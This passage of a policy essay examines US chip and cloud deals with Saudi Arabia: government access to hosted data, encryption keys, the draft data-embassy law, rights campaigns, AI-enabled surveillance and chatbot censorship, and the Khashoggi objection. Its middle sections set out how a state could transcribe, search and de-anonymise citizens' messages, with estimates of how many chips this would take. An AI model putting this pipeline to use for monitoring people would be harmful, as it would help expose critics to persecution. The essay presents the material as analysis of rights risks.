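A better reply is that the government can already reach much of the data. A Saudi bank or hospital has to obey Saudi orders wherever it stores its records, so moving them from Frankfurt to Riyadh changes less than the campaigns sometimes suggest. The move still matters because officials could go to the cloud provider without the bank finding out. The reply also doesn't apply to foreign customers, who may have no other connection to the kingdom.

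### Employees, insiders and physical access

Officials could also put pressure on the people who run the data centre. The 2021 joint statement to Google, which Human Rights Watch published, says that in 2017 the Saudi authorities arrested a Saudi partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. They also detained prominent businessmen that year and pressed them to hand over assets in exchange for their release. The statement doesn't connect either episode to a demand for data, but both suggest that working for a well-known international firm offers little protection.

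A provider can reduce this risk by giving its Riyadh staff no access to customers' files, so that an arrested engineer has nothing to hand over. But the government would still be holding the engineer, and managers in Seattle would have to choose between an employee's freedom and a customer's privacy. It's hard to predict what they would do, and a company has little reason to discuss the question publicly.

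A recruited insider is harder to detect than an employee under open pressure. The Twitter case happened in California, so keeping data out of Saudi Arabia does not remove this danger. A local data centre makes recruitment easier, because more of the staff and their families live under the government doing the recruiting. In February 2021, Human Rights Watch asked Google how it would vet employees with access to the Saudi region. Common defences include requiring two people to approve each lookup and logging every one. Logs mainly help investigators after someone's details have already leaked. Twitter's logs helped to convict Abouammo years later.

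Finally, police could enter the data center and remove drives, copy them, or attach equipment to the network cables. Large cloud providers encrypt their drives and spread each customer's data over many of them, so a stolen drive is usually worthless by itself. A running machine is more useful to an intruder because it has to hold data in readable form to process it. If Humain, a state company, operates the site, its employees will already have access to the building.

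### What customer-held keys can protect

Encryption is the main technical answer to this objection, and how much it helps depends on who holds the keys. By default the cloud provider holds them and can decrypt the data if ordered to.

With customer-held keys, the system encrypts each file with a separate data key, then encrypts that data key with a master key that never leaves the customer's equipment in, say, Frankfurt. The data centre in Riyadh stores both the encrypted file and its encrypted data key. To open the file, a machine in Riyadh sends the encrypted data key to the customer's server in Frankfurt, which decrypts it and sends it back. If the customer refuses, nobody in Riyadh can read the file. A prosecutor who served a demand on the provider would get scrambled text, as would a corrupt technician or a thief with a stolen drive.

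(Many products sold as "customer-managed keys" are weaker than this. The customer sets the rules for using the master key, but the key sits in the provider's own hardware, which may be in the same country as the data.)

The method leaves some large gaps because a computer has to decrypt data to process it, and an AI model has to receive a question unencrypted to answer it. While the data is decrypted, someone with enough control over the machine might be able to copy it from memory. Some newer processors, including Nvidia's, keep memory encrypted even from the data centre's operator and let the customer verify which software is running before releasing a key. This helps a good deal against an administrator who tries to read the data, but less against a government with free access to the building, because researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken several of these schemes.

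Encryption also does little to hide who is using a service, when, and from which internet address. This can be the most dangerous information for an anonymous critic. Abouammo looked up such records at Twitter, where the posts themselves were already public.

If a customer who holds their own encryption key is in Saudi Arabia, the police can ask them for it. Customer-held keys therefore protect a European company archiving its files in Riyadh well, but they give very little protection to a Saudi student typing questions into a chatbot.

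### The draft Global AI Hub Law

The Saudi government has proposed a partial remedy. On 14 April 2025 its telecoms and technology regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, published a draft Global AI Hub Law. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes the draft's central idea, the "data embassy", which is a private data centre in the kingdom that hosts a foreign entity's data and services under a foreign country's laws. Estonia and Luxembourg set the precedent with a 2017 agreement, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*.

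Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law provides for three types of hub. A foreign state, called the "guest country" in the draft, would have sole charge of a private hub (DGA Group, *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law*, 2025). Extended and virtual hubs leave more room for commercial operators. Despite its title, the law would cover much more than AI. The lawyer O'Connell notes in *KSA* that the draft uses the term "advanced technologies", which is broad enough to include data centre operations and cross-border data handling generally.

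On paper, a data embassy would protect foreign customers from the first danger, because a Saudi prosecutor would have no lawful way to demand data governed by another country's law. But the building and its staff would still be in Saudi Arabia. Estonia could rely on Luxembourg's courts to enforce their agreement if a minister wanted to ignore it, while a country with a data embassy in Riyadh would mostly be relying on Saudi goodwill and its own diplomatic weight. The scheme also would not protect Saudis who use ordinary domestic services, and they are the people most at risk from their own government.

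The law does not appear to be in force. The consultation closed on 14 May 2025. In December 2025, Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* reported that the final text was still unpublished, that observers expected it in early 2026, and that the law would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette. In June 2026, Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* described the law as still under review, and there is no sign of its adoption since.

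Some supporters saw the draft law as a way to get American chips. Analysts told Computer Weekly in 2025 that embassy status might persuade the United States to allow exports it had been blocking. The United States approved chips for Humain that November, while the law was still a draft, which removed one reason to pass it quickly.

### The campaigns against Google, Microsoft and Amazon

The campaigners hold companies to the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The principles ask each company to carry out human rights due diligence, a process for finding, preventing and reporting the harm its business may do to people's rights. The company should consult the people who might be harmed, and it keeps this responsibility even where the local government ignores its own duties. The principles are not a treaty, and no court enforces them directly, but Google and Microsoft have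 both publicly committed to them, Microsoft in its *Global Human Rights Statement*, so the campaigners can ask both companies to keep that commitment.

In January 2021, the digital rights organisation Access Now and CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, wrote to Google to ask which user data its Saudi cloud region would hold, how Google would secure it, and what access the Saudi government would have. Google replied that there had been an independent human rights assessment and that it had taken steps in response, but it did not say what the assessment had found or what the steps were.

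Thirty-two organisations issued their joint statement later in 2021, asking Google to halt the project until it could publicly demonstrate how it would prevent harm. They asked it to consult regional rights groups, publish a summary of its findings, and say which kinds of government request it would refuse. They were also concerned that Google was setting up the cloud region with Saudi Aramco.

In 2023, 18 groups asked Microsoft to suspend its plans for a Saudi data centre. Access Now, ALQST and Human Rights Watch signed again, and this time the groups wanted the findings published in full. Microsoft had already replied to a letter from Human Rights Watch, but only off the record. In its two-paragraph public answer, Microsoft (2023) asserts that a Saudi data centre "would be consistent with" its commitment to fundamental rights, and refers readers to two general policy documents.

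The Amazon campaign was smaller. In the spring of 2024, Access Now's *Bad for human rights and for business* called on the company to halt its Saudi region. Access Now had asked Amazon Web Services how it would protect people's data from unlawful government access, and described the answer as "brief, inadequate, and dismissive". No rights group appears to have issued a new statement in 2026, even though the region is due to open within weeks.

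All three projects went ahead. Google opened its region in Dammam in November 2023. Microsoft finished building a data centre in December 2024, according to a shareholder resolution in PRI's *Report on Data Operations in Human Rights Hotspots at Microsoft Corporation*. Amazon is proceeding with its region.

The groups did win some smaller concessions. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now, CIPPIC flag serious human rights concerns with new Google Cloud* (2021) records that Google deleted references to Snap, the maker of Snapchat, from its blog post about the Saudi region after the first letter. Microsoft has also published a longer explanation of how it decides where to build.

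### Shareholder votes

Some of the campaigners then turned to the companies' investors. In 2022 the campaign group SumOfUs, now called Ekō, led a resolution asking Alphabet, Google's parent company, to commission an assessment of cloud centres in countries with poor human rights records, but it failed. Access Now's *Google's plans in Saudi Arabia* (2022) reports that 57.6% of independent shareholders supported the resolution, while Alphabet's founders and executives, whose shares carry extra votes, voted against it. The report also gives a figure of 17.06%, apparently the share of all votes in favour.

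SumOfUs (2023) asked shareholders to support a similar proposal the next year. According to Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2023), the proposal's backers complained that Alphabet still had not published the Saudi assessment or said what it had done in response. The proposal also failed.

Microsoft's shareholder votes are a better guide to investor opinion, because its shares all carry the same voting power. In December 2024, 32.03% of the votes supported a request for a report on placing data centres in "countries of significant human rights concern", with Saudi Arabia as the main example. Governance Intelligence's *Proposal on Microsoft's overseas datacenter locations garners support* (2024) notes that governance experts generally consider this a significant level of support. A year later the same request got 27.48%. Just over 26% of the votes at the 2025 meeting supported another proposal,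 on whether Microsoft's due diligence catches customers who misuse its AI and cloud products. GeekWire reports that this proposal had 58 co-filers and the backing of the voting adviser Institutional Shareholder Services, which rarely endorses a first-time proposal.

These resolutions asked for reports, so an investor who approved of the data centre could still vote for them. They were also advisory, so even a majority vote would not have bound the board.

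A 2024 shareholder resolution on how Amazon's cloud business vets customers did not pass. It argued that Amazon Web Services already serves several governments with a history of abuses, according to Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024). At Alphabet in 2026, a broader proposal about surveillance and other risks from the data Google handles won 6.03% of the vote, according to PRI. Microsoft's shareholders meet on 8 December 2026. IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice group, has published a proposal for this year arguing that weak due diligence has already led to a boycott campaign against Microsoft and open opposition from its own employees.

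### Which of the companies' answers outsiders can check

Microsoft has given the most detailed defence of the three. Its board says an independent firm with human rights expertise assessed the Saudi project, consulted experts in the region and elsewhere, and recommended ways to reduce the risks. This answers the shareholders' complaint that there was no evidence of any assessment. But Microsoft, like Google, has kept the assessment private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found minor problems or grave ones, or how many of the recommendations the company followed.

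Limits on what a company sells are easier to verify than limits on whom it sells to. Microsoft explains in *Operating datacenters in countries or regions with human rights challenges* that it may exclude consumer services, facial recognition, or customers such as law enforcement agencies. Cloud providers publish lists of the services available in each region, so an outsider could check whether facial recognition was on sale in Saudi Arabia. Customer lists are usually confidential, so an outsider would probably not notice a new contract with the police. The policy describes what Microsoft typically does and makes no specific promise about Saudi Arabia.

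Amazon's plans make it harder to exclude the state. Its cloud region will serve government bodies under the kingdom's regulatory and security requirements, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. Amazon could still refuse to serve the security agencies, but it has not publicly committed to doing so.

Twice a year, Microsoft publishes a transparency report showing how many demands for customer data it received from each government, how many it rejected, and how often it disclosed the content of files or messages. Outsiders could use these reports to spot a sudden rise in Saudi demands. But the figures count only requests made through formal channels, so a similar report from Twitter in 2015 would have missed everything that Abouammo and Alzabarah looked up. A low number might mean that Saudi officials were seeking little data, or that they had found an easier way to get it.

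Microsoft and Google also undergo some outside auditing as members of the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics. Its assessors read internal documents and interview employees, which campaigners cannot do. Their detailed reports go confidentially to the alliance's board, and the public gets a shorter version. Both companies have also signed the Trusted Cloud Principles, which commit them to consistent human rights standards worldwide. No recognised body oversees those principles, an objection raised in the Microsoft resolution in PRI's *Report on Data Operations in Human Rights Hotspots*.

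In *Mapping Tech Companies' Cloud Expansion in the Gulf*, SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Beirut, examined the current and planned data centres of nine companies in six Gulf states in 2025. Six of the companies are American (Amazon, Equinix, IBM, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) and three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). Researchers spent eight months gathering information from company announcements, government websites and news reports. SMEX criticises the companies for offering no public evidence of their human rights assessments, and warns that host governments could gain "unobstructed access" to the region's data.

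The first of those points is well supported, since the researchers were looking for published evidence. The warning about access is an inference from Saudi and Emirati law and past conduct, and a survey of press releases couldn't have detected officials reading anyone's files. SMEX mainly proposes that the United States pass a law requiring American companies to carry out and publish these assessments. Outsiders could then check the companies' most important answer, which none of the campaigns has made possible so far.

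### Data centres that train models for foreign customers

The cloud campaigns were about data storage, but much of the new computing power in Saudi Arabia is for AI. How far their objection applies to the new chips depends on what the chips are used for.

Most of the data objection does not apply if an American company uses a Saudi site only to train a model on public web pages and licensed books. A Saudi official who copied the training data would learn little about anyone that a search engine could not reveal. Snap made a similar defense in 2021, when it said that only cached "public content" passed through Google's cloud. Theft of the finished model would be a serious security problem, but not mainly a privacy one. The local staff would still be as exposed to pressure as staff at any other Saudi site.

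The objection regains some force if the training data includes users' conversations or photographs of identifiable people. It applies almost fully once the site is used to answer questions. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages, religious doubts and politics, and in Saudi Arabia people can be imprisoned for what they say about some of those subjects. Providers often keep these conversations for a while, and a user in Cairo or London may not know which country's machines produced the answer.

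Few of the planned sites seem to be only for training models. Amazon, for example, intends to use its share of Humain's AI Zone for both training and running them. It names stc Group, a large Saudi telecoms provider, among its future AI customers in the kingdom. Amazon hasn't said what stc will run, and it may be something routine, such as network maintenance. But telecoms companies also hold call records and location data, so outsiders can learn very little about the risk from the label "AI workload".

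A provider could settle much of this by publishing which countries' users it serves from Saudi Arabia, how long it keeps their conversations there, and who holds the encryption keys. This information would matter most to foreigners and Saudis abroad, but would do little for people whose records the Saudi government already has, because the government can process those records on Humain's machines and needs only the chips from an American company.

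## What advanced chips and models could add to surveillance and censorship

Saudi agencies hold detailed records on the people they govern, and they have obtained more through spyware and a paid Twitter employee. A state can employ only so many officers to go through this material. Since 2025, rights groups have argued that AI will do that work for the Saudi government, and that Humain's chips and partnerships will therefore expand both surveillance and official control of information.

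Americans for Democracy & Human Rights in Bahrain (ADHRB) published *US-Saudi AI Deal and the Dangers of AI Surveillance in Saudi Arabia* in the month of the first chip announcement. The group predicts that the authorities will use face recognition on street cameras and on pictures in social media posts. It also says the kingdom has no binding rules on AI, only unenforceable guidelines.

The Gulf Centre for Human Rights (GCHR) is more concerned about AI's effect on what people read. Its *In the “AI race” human rights should not be left behind* (2025) points out that language models affect how people find information and understand events, and that governments can use them to write smears. It says that without safeguards, investment in Humain "will further restrict the online civic space".

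SMEX, the Beirut group that surveyed the Gulf's cloud projects, fears that AI chips could help authoritarian governments "scale repression faster and with greater precision than ever before". The New York-based Human Rights Foundation (HRF) took up the subject in 2026, when the French AI developer Mistral announced a partnership with Humain to build "sovereign AI", meaning models and data under Saudi control. HRF asks whether the partnership could strengthen surveillance and censorship, but does not claim to know.

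All four groups base their argument on the government's past conduct and on what AI can do in general. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how much the American chips and models would add to what Saudi agencies can already do.

### What AI changes for a security service

If an interior ministry wanted to find everyone who had complained privately about the Neom evictions, officers searching by hand could check only a few suspects. AI makes it practical to check everyone whose messages the ministry can obtain.

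The ministry would need to turn recorded phone calls into text, which is harder in Arabic than in English. People write formal documents in Modern Standard Arabic but speak regional dialects, and a listener from Riyadh may struggle to understand Moroccan speech. Many people also type their dialect in Latin letters, a style called Arabizi. A model with enough dialect in its training data can transcribe dialect speech, read Arabizi, and translate both into formal Arabic or English.

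The ministry could then search the text by meaning. An embedding model converts each message into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and messages with similar meanings get similar lists. An officer types a description of what he wants, and the software converts it the same way and returns the messages with the closest numbers. A search for complaints about evictions for Neom can find a bitter remark about an uncle's house by the sea, even if it mentions neither Neom nor eviction. A larger model can read the closest few thousand messages and discard the irrelevant ones.

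If the author used an anonymous account, software can use locations, times, contacts and spelling habits to estimate the probability that the account belongs to the same person as a phone contract or a travel record. Face recognition works much like the message search. It turns a face into a list of numbers, compares that list with the lists for known faces, and reports a match when two are close enough. If police set a loose threshold for a match, they will find more of the people they want but also stop more people by mistake.

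The best public evidence that Saudi agencies use these methods comes from civilian work. Humain says the Ministry of Commerce uses its cloud to detect fraud, which probably involves linking records. Saudi officials promote AI camera systems for managing crowds of pilgrims in Mecca. The kingdom also has speech recognition for Arabic dialects. Humain's chatbot accepts speech in several of them, according to Arab Times' *Saudi-backed Humain rolls out Arabic-focused AI platform* (2025).

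None of the four groups documents a Saudi security agency using AI to search private messages or to identify a critic by face. SMEX's most detailed example of AI policing is Oyoon, a network run by the police in Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates. The lack of a documented Saudi case is weak evidence that none exists, because security agencies don't usually advertise such systems. Outside researchers needed years of technical work to trace Pegasus to a Saudi operator.

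### How many chips would it take to read every message?

A rough calculation helps show whether the supply of chips limits this kind of surveillance. Saudi Arabia has about 35 million people. Assume that each sends 50 messages a day, that a message averages 40 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and that one chip can read 10,000 tokens a second.

35 million × 50 × 40 = 70 billion tokens a day

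70 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds = about 810,000 tokens a second

810,000 ÷ 10,000 = 81 chips

That is 0.23% of the 35,000 chips that the United States approved for Humain in November 2025. The agency would need somewhat more, because the model must also process its instructions and generate a verdict on each message. Evening peaks in traffic would add to the number, though the agency could clear the backlog overnight.

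The chip's speed is the least certain input. One way to check it is to count the operations a model performs, which is roughly two per token for every parameter it uses. The largest of the Arabic models in *Jais 3* (2026) uses about 23.6 billion parameters for each token, so it needs some 47 billion operations. A chip that sustained a quadrillion operations a second, well below the peak Nvidia advertises for its current generation, would therefore read about 21,000 tokens a second, which suggests that 10,000 is a cautious figure.

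Published speeds are harder to use. Humain said in August 2025 that its Saudi service ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at over 500 tokens a second and the smaller gpt-oss-20B at 1,000, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain, Groq deploy OpenAI’s new models in Saudi Arabia*. These speeds don't give a rate per chip, because the service may spread one model over many chips and serve many users at once. As a pessimistic case, if each chip managed only 500 tokens a second, the job would take about 1,620 chips, or 4.6% of the approval. The 1,024 Qualcomm processors that Humain installed in its first batch could do it if each managed about 790 tokens a second.

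Audio needs more hardware than text. If everyone spent ten minutes a day on the phone, counting each person's ten minutes separately, the calls would produce 5.8 million hours of sound a day. If each chip transcribed 100 hours of speech per hour, transcribing it all would take about 2,430 chips running around the clock. Reading the transcripts would then take little computing power, since ten minutes of talk contains about as much text as the 50 messages.

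Video can require far more. According to SMEX, the police aimed to have 300,000 cameras in Oyoon by 2023. If a Saudi network of that size sent one picture a second from each camera to a general-purpose model, and each picture took up 300 tokens, the model would have to process 90 million tokens a second.

| Task | Assumed speed of one chip | Chips needed | Share of 35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every text message | 10,000 tokens a second | 81 | 0.2% |
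| Read every text message, pessimistic case | 500 tokens a second | 1,620 | 4.6% |
| Transcribe ten minutes of calls per person | 100 hours of audio an hour | 2,430 | 6.9% |
| Describe pictures from 300,000 cameras | 10,000 tokens a second | 9,000 | 26% |

The speeds for audio and video are guesses, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten. A general-purpose model also uses more computing power than face recognition needs. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 contract in which a city police department in north-east China ordered a face recognition system to cover at least 30 million people, nearly the population of Saudi Arabia. Chips have advanced several generations since then.

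A government needs so few chips to process text that even a much smaller American approval would not have stopped it. The calculation assumes that the agency already has a copy of every message, and getting those copies is probably harder than getting the chips. Popular messaging apps encrypt messages between the two phones, so a telephone company can't hand over their contents. Spyware gets around the encryption, but only on the phones it infects. Agencies can easily collect public posts, ordinary phone calls, SMS messages, and the state's own files. More chips would help them use this material but would not give them the encrypted chats.

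### Open-weight models that are already available

An agency would also need a model. Humain began hosting OpenAI's two gpt-oss models inside Saudi Arabia in August 2025, three months before Washington approved the 35,000 Nvidia-class chips. The models run on hardware from the American company Groq (unrelated to xAI's Grok). Public institutions as well as companies can use them, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN deploys OpenAI’s latest open-source models on Groq platform inside Saudi Arabia* (2025).

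These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. OpenAI could not see what a Saudi ministry did with its copy, and could not take it back. The same is true of Whisper, OpenAI's open model for transcribing speech. Groq already runs Whisper at large scale, according to Groq and HUMAIN (2025).

Arabic models have since improved. In November 2026, a university in Abu Dhabi and its partners released *Jais 3*, a family of six models, the smallest of which can run on a phone. The largest has 375 billion parameters and is competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on Arabic tests. The developers trained all six on the major dialects and Arabizi, and trained them to search the web, run other software, and read PDFs and spreadsheets. They also published the training recipe and intermediate versions, which a Saudi team could use to adapt the models further.

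HRF generally welcomes open-weight models, because a dissident can run one on a phone without any company or government seeing the questions. A security agency can also run one without the developer seeing how it is used. HRF notes that the strongest open-weight models come from China, so American developers could not prevent this use by withholding their own.

Even if Washington had kept all American frontier models out of Saudi Arabia, Saudi agencies would still have models that can sort messages. They would have had more trouble replacing American chips, but they need few chips to process text.

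### The objectors' reply

Critics of the deals can accept that a government could read everyone's messages once with 81 chips and still object to it having tens of thousands. With that many, it could also monitor calls and camera footage, and search years of stored material whenever its interests changed, without turning away paying customers.

More accurate models would also make mass surveillance more practical by reducing false alarms. If 35 million people each sent 50 messages a day, they would send 1.75 billion in total. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 17.5 million false alarms daily, far more than any police force could follow up. A model that wrongly flagged 0.01% would produce 175,000, which is still a lot, but officers could rank them and look at the worst.

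Models are often more accurate when they reason at length before answering, but this takes more processing. If a model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning about every message, the agency would need about 2,000 chips at the assumed speed. Models usually write more slowly than they read, and at 1,000 tokens a second per chip, the agency would need about 20,000 chips, more than half the number the US approved. A sensible agency would instead have a small model screen every message and a more capable one examine the 1% it flagged. The reasoning would then require only 20 to 200 additional chips.

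The argument about Arabic was stronger in 2025. *Jais 3* cites an earlier test in which three open models scored 7 to 15 percentage points lower in Arabic than in English, and reports that dialects are harder still. It also reports that further training on Arabic raised the average Arabic scores of its starting models by 9 to 35 points. That training takes chips and skilled engineers, so having both was a real advantage in 2025. Anyone can now download the result, so a Saudi agency gains less by repeating the work, though it might still want a model tuned to its own files.

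The objectors acknowledge that better Arabic models have benefits. SMEX complains that Meta's moderation systems, which work best in English, wrongly remove a lot of Arabic speech, including political speech. It argues that models built in the region could do better, but objects to who controls them.

Expertise seems to me the most durable part of the reply, because open-weight models don't supply the people needed to connect the databases, measure the errors and keep the machines running. In July 2026 Humain and the Canadian developer Cohere agreed to build computing infrastructure and develop "sovereign" models together (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia’s Humain, Canada’s Cohere join forces on AI infrastructure*, 2026). Mistral has promised similar work. Engineers who learn from these projects could later take jobs with a security agency, and no export licence can take away what they have learned.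 It is very hard for outsiders to measure how much of this has happened.

### Evidence from China on whether AI surveillance works

The best statistical evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government comes from China. Beraja and colleagues used a database of nearly three million government contracts to identify the face recognition systems that local police and other security bodies had bought. They combined these purchases with 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

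Police buy more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a district around a city) rose by one standard deviation, security bodies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more face recognition in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity varies.

This makes it difficult to tell whether the purchases work, since the places with the most AI are also the places with the most trouble. The economists got around this with the weather. Conditions such as thunder affect whether people gather, especially when protests are already happening elsewhere in China. An algorithm picked the weather measures that best predicted unrest, and the economists then asked whether protest-prone weather produced less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. In simplified form, they estimated:

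Unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI) + other factors

Here "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather alone. The estimates were about 0.92 for b and −0.23 for c, so one standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of protest-prone weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half, but cameras alone did not suppress unrest.

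The extra pictures from cameras were of little use until the police had software to analyse them, which complicates the idea that data is the main limit. Police departments that bought AI later hired fewer officers and put a larger share of new recruits in desk jobs.

Two checks support the finding. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other civilian bodies had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments. A history of unrest made no clear difference either. Unlike the weather, though, the AI purchases weren't random, so some other difference between the prefectures could still explain the result. The main estimate is also imprecise. Its simplest version passes only the loosest of the usual tests for statistical significance, though it does better when population is accounted for.

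This result is hard to apply to Saudi Arabia. The study measures public unrest, whereas many of the known Saudi cases involve one person posting from home. It covers face recognition bought before 2020, and the new chips would mostly run language models. China also had the cameras, the police databases and thousands of domestic AI firms. The study does not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. I think it is good evidence that AI can strengthen a capable police state, but it gives almost no indication of how large the effect would be in Saudi Arabia.

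The paper also found that firms that won a security contract after local unrest had produced nearly 50% more software two years later, much of it for commercial customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. If Humain's work for the Saudi state had a similar effect, the company could build expertise through government contracts and then sell it abroad.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared case studies of six systems, including a police data platform in China, licence plate readers in the United States and face recognition vans in Britain. Features that enabled abuse included administrative data pooled for police use, gaps in regulation, and staff who ignored the rules for human review. None of the six systems is Saudi, although the kingdom's surveillance laws leave similar gaps. The paper also selected systems with known problems,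 so the comparison can't show which feature matters most.

### Humain's chatbot

Governments can also use AI to influence what people read. A chatbot's developer can leave sources critical of the government out of the training text, or reward the model for avoiding certain subjects. The operator can add hidden instructions to every conversation, limit which websites the chatbot searches, or delete an answer before the user sees it. Outsiders may be unable to tell these methods apart, because they may all look like the same polite refusal.

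Humain launched Humain Chat in August 2025, using its ALLaM model. A government agency, the Saudi Data and AI Authority, began the project before Humain took it over. Gizmodo's *Saudi AI Firm Launches Halal Chatbot* relays Bloomberg's suggestion that the chatbot might therefore comply with official censorship requests. Kahn reports that ALLaM's makers designed it partly to avoid politically sensitive topics. This is somewhat better evidence, though avoiding such topics could mean anything from caution about religious disputes to silence about political prisoners.

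The published tests don't show whether Humain Chat censors political content. In *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, Nacar (2025) gave the chatbot 23 prompts five times each and had three other AI models grade the 115 answers. It averaged 4.54 out of 5 for safety, but the evaluation had no category for political censorship. The safety prompts mostly checked whether the chatbot would resist manipulation, and a refusal often counted as a good answer, so a heavily censored chatbot could have scored just as well.

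*SalamahBench* (2026) tested ALLaM on harmful requests in categories such as weapons and hate. ALLaM gave harmful answers to 19.5% of the weapons requests in Modern Standard Arabic, compared with 7.4% to 14.3% in five dialects. A test for censorship would therefore need to cover dialects too, since a model can treat the same subject differently in each.

Testing Saudi-owned Humain Chat for censorship would require comparing it with other chatbots. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that models from Mistral and two Chinese developers refused questions about political figures most often in Arabic, although none of the three developers has a Saudi owner. Some refusals occurred because the model lacked information about the person. If Humain Chat declined to discuss Khashoggi's killing, that would be suspicious, but much more so if other models of similar quality answered.

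Governments can also influence chatbots they don't control. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found across six studies that government control of the media affects what models say about politics, because state media text ends up in the training data. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author, has since tested newer models and found that they complete state media phrases from memory substantially more often. A model can reproduce a slogan from memory without supporting it in its answers, but the problem has evidently persisted as models have improved.

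Chatbots that cite news sites can also favor state-controlled outlets. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined 2,961 citations in 16 countries and found that, when asked in the national language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations in the national language, against 6.0% in English. These are averages, not Saudi figures, but a Saudi who avoids Humain Chat and asks an American chatbot in Arabic may still get more of the official view than someone asking in English.

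### The plan to deploy Grok nationwide

The xAI agreement of November 2025 could affect both surveillance and censorship. xAI plans to deploy Grok across Saudi Arabia and connect it to Humain One, Humain's platform for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. The companies intend the platform for both government and business. There seems to be no public report that the national rollout has begun.

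A ministry could use such agents to process permits, but also to link records or summarise intercepted messages, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish the administrative work from the surveillance. Open-weight models can already do much of this, so Grok may appeal to a security agency mainly because a finished product with engineers to support it is more convenient. Citizens' questions to Grok would be a new source of information, however, and whoever kept the logs would hold the kind of private text that encrypted apps keep out of the government's reach.

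The risk of censorship depends on how much of the country comes to rely on Grok. A single instruction added to the Saudi version could change the answers in every school and office that used it. People with access to other chatbots could still compare answers. Because xAI offers Grok in other countries, outsiders could also repeatedly ask both versions the same questions about Khashoggi or the Neom evictions, in the same Arabic dialect. A consistent difference would be hard to explain as an accident.

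## The objection that the deals reward a government that escaped punishment

Some critics object to who receives the chips, and would do so even if Humain used them only for harmless work such as checking company registrations and captioning videos for Adobe. US intelligence assessed that the crown prince approved the operation in which Jamal Khashoggi died, though no court has ruled on his part in it. Seven years after the killing, the United States let a company he chairs buy some of the world's most sought-after technology. The critics say the sale shows him and other rulers that killing a journalist has no lasting consequences.

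The objection mixes three claims. The complicity claim is that the people making the deals share in the Saudi government's wrongs. The legitimation claim is that the deals improve the crown prince's standing. The lost deterrence claim is that the deals remove a penalty that might have discouraged him, or someone like him, from killing again. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader could accept one and reject the others.

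### The White House meeting of November 2025

On 18 November 2025 the crown prince made his first visit to the White House since the killing. According to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia* (2025), Trump opened the meeting by calling the crown prince's work "incredible in terms of human rights and everything else". When a reporter asked about export licences for advanced chips, Trump said "we're negotiating that right now". The crown prince said that Saudi Arabia would spend about $50 billion on semiconductors in the short term.

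An ABC News reporter then asked the crown prince why Americans should trust him, given what US intelligence had concluded about the murder. Trump answered first. He called Khashoggi "extremely controversial", said that a lot of people hadn't liked him and that "things happen", and insisted the crown prince "knew nothing about it". He also told the reporter not to embarrass his guest. Trump gave no evidence for his claim, which contradicts the 2021 intelligence assessment.

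The crown prince spoke mostly about the attacks of 11 September 2001, which the reporter had also raised. He called the journalist's death painful and "a huge mistake", without saying whose mistake it was. He said that Saudi Arabia had investigated properly and improved its system so that nothing like it would happen again.

The Commerce Department announced the chip approvals for Humain and G42 the next day, while the two leaders attended a business forum, according to SpaceDaily. Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had been at the White House dinner the night before. The Star's *Elon Musk, Marc Benioff and Jensen Huang join Trump's Saudi dinner* (2025) reports that some of the dinner guests announced AI deals at the forum.

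### Khashoggi's colleagues, his widow and the press-freedom groups

The people closest to Khashoggi objected mainly to the welcome and to Trump's words. In a statement that doesn't mention chips, DAWN (2025), the rights organisation Khashoggi founded, accused Trump of selling American military protection to a "reckless, impulsive dictator" for personal and corporate gain. Its advocacy director, Raed Jarrar, said Trump had Khashoggi's blood on his hands.

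Karen Attiah, the editor who hired Khashoggi at the Washington Post, wrote that the "Saudification of America" was under way, according to Columbia Journalism Review. But Attiah (2025) considered the reconciliation "perhaps inevitable", because Trump had spoken for years about how much he liked the Saudis and their money.

Khashoggi's widow, Hanan Elatr, was more cautious than most campaigners about blaming the crown prince. She says in CBS News' *Jamal Khashoggi's widow describes "7 years of hell" after Saudi journalist's killing* (2025) that she is "not sure 100%" he gave the order, because she has no intelligence service to help her find out. She was hurt by Trump's description of her husband, which she said "kind of justifies a crime", but she also saw an opportunity for the two leaders to make Saudi Arabia more tolerant. She wants her husband's remains, an official apology and compensation,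 according to Free Malaysia Today's *Khashoggi’s widow distraught over Trump’s meeting with prince* (2025). Saudi Arabia disputes her standing to ask for these, saying the couple never properly registered their marriage.

Before the visit, the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) and ten other groups urged US officials to press the crown prince to release detained journalists, activists and writers (*CPJ, partners call on US to prioritize rights*, 2025). Like Elatr, these groups seem to have wanted the United States to ask for something in return for the welcome, which is milder than demanding that it refuse all dealings.

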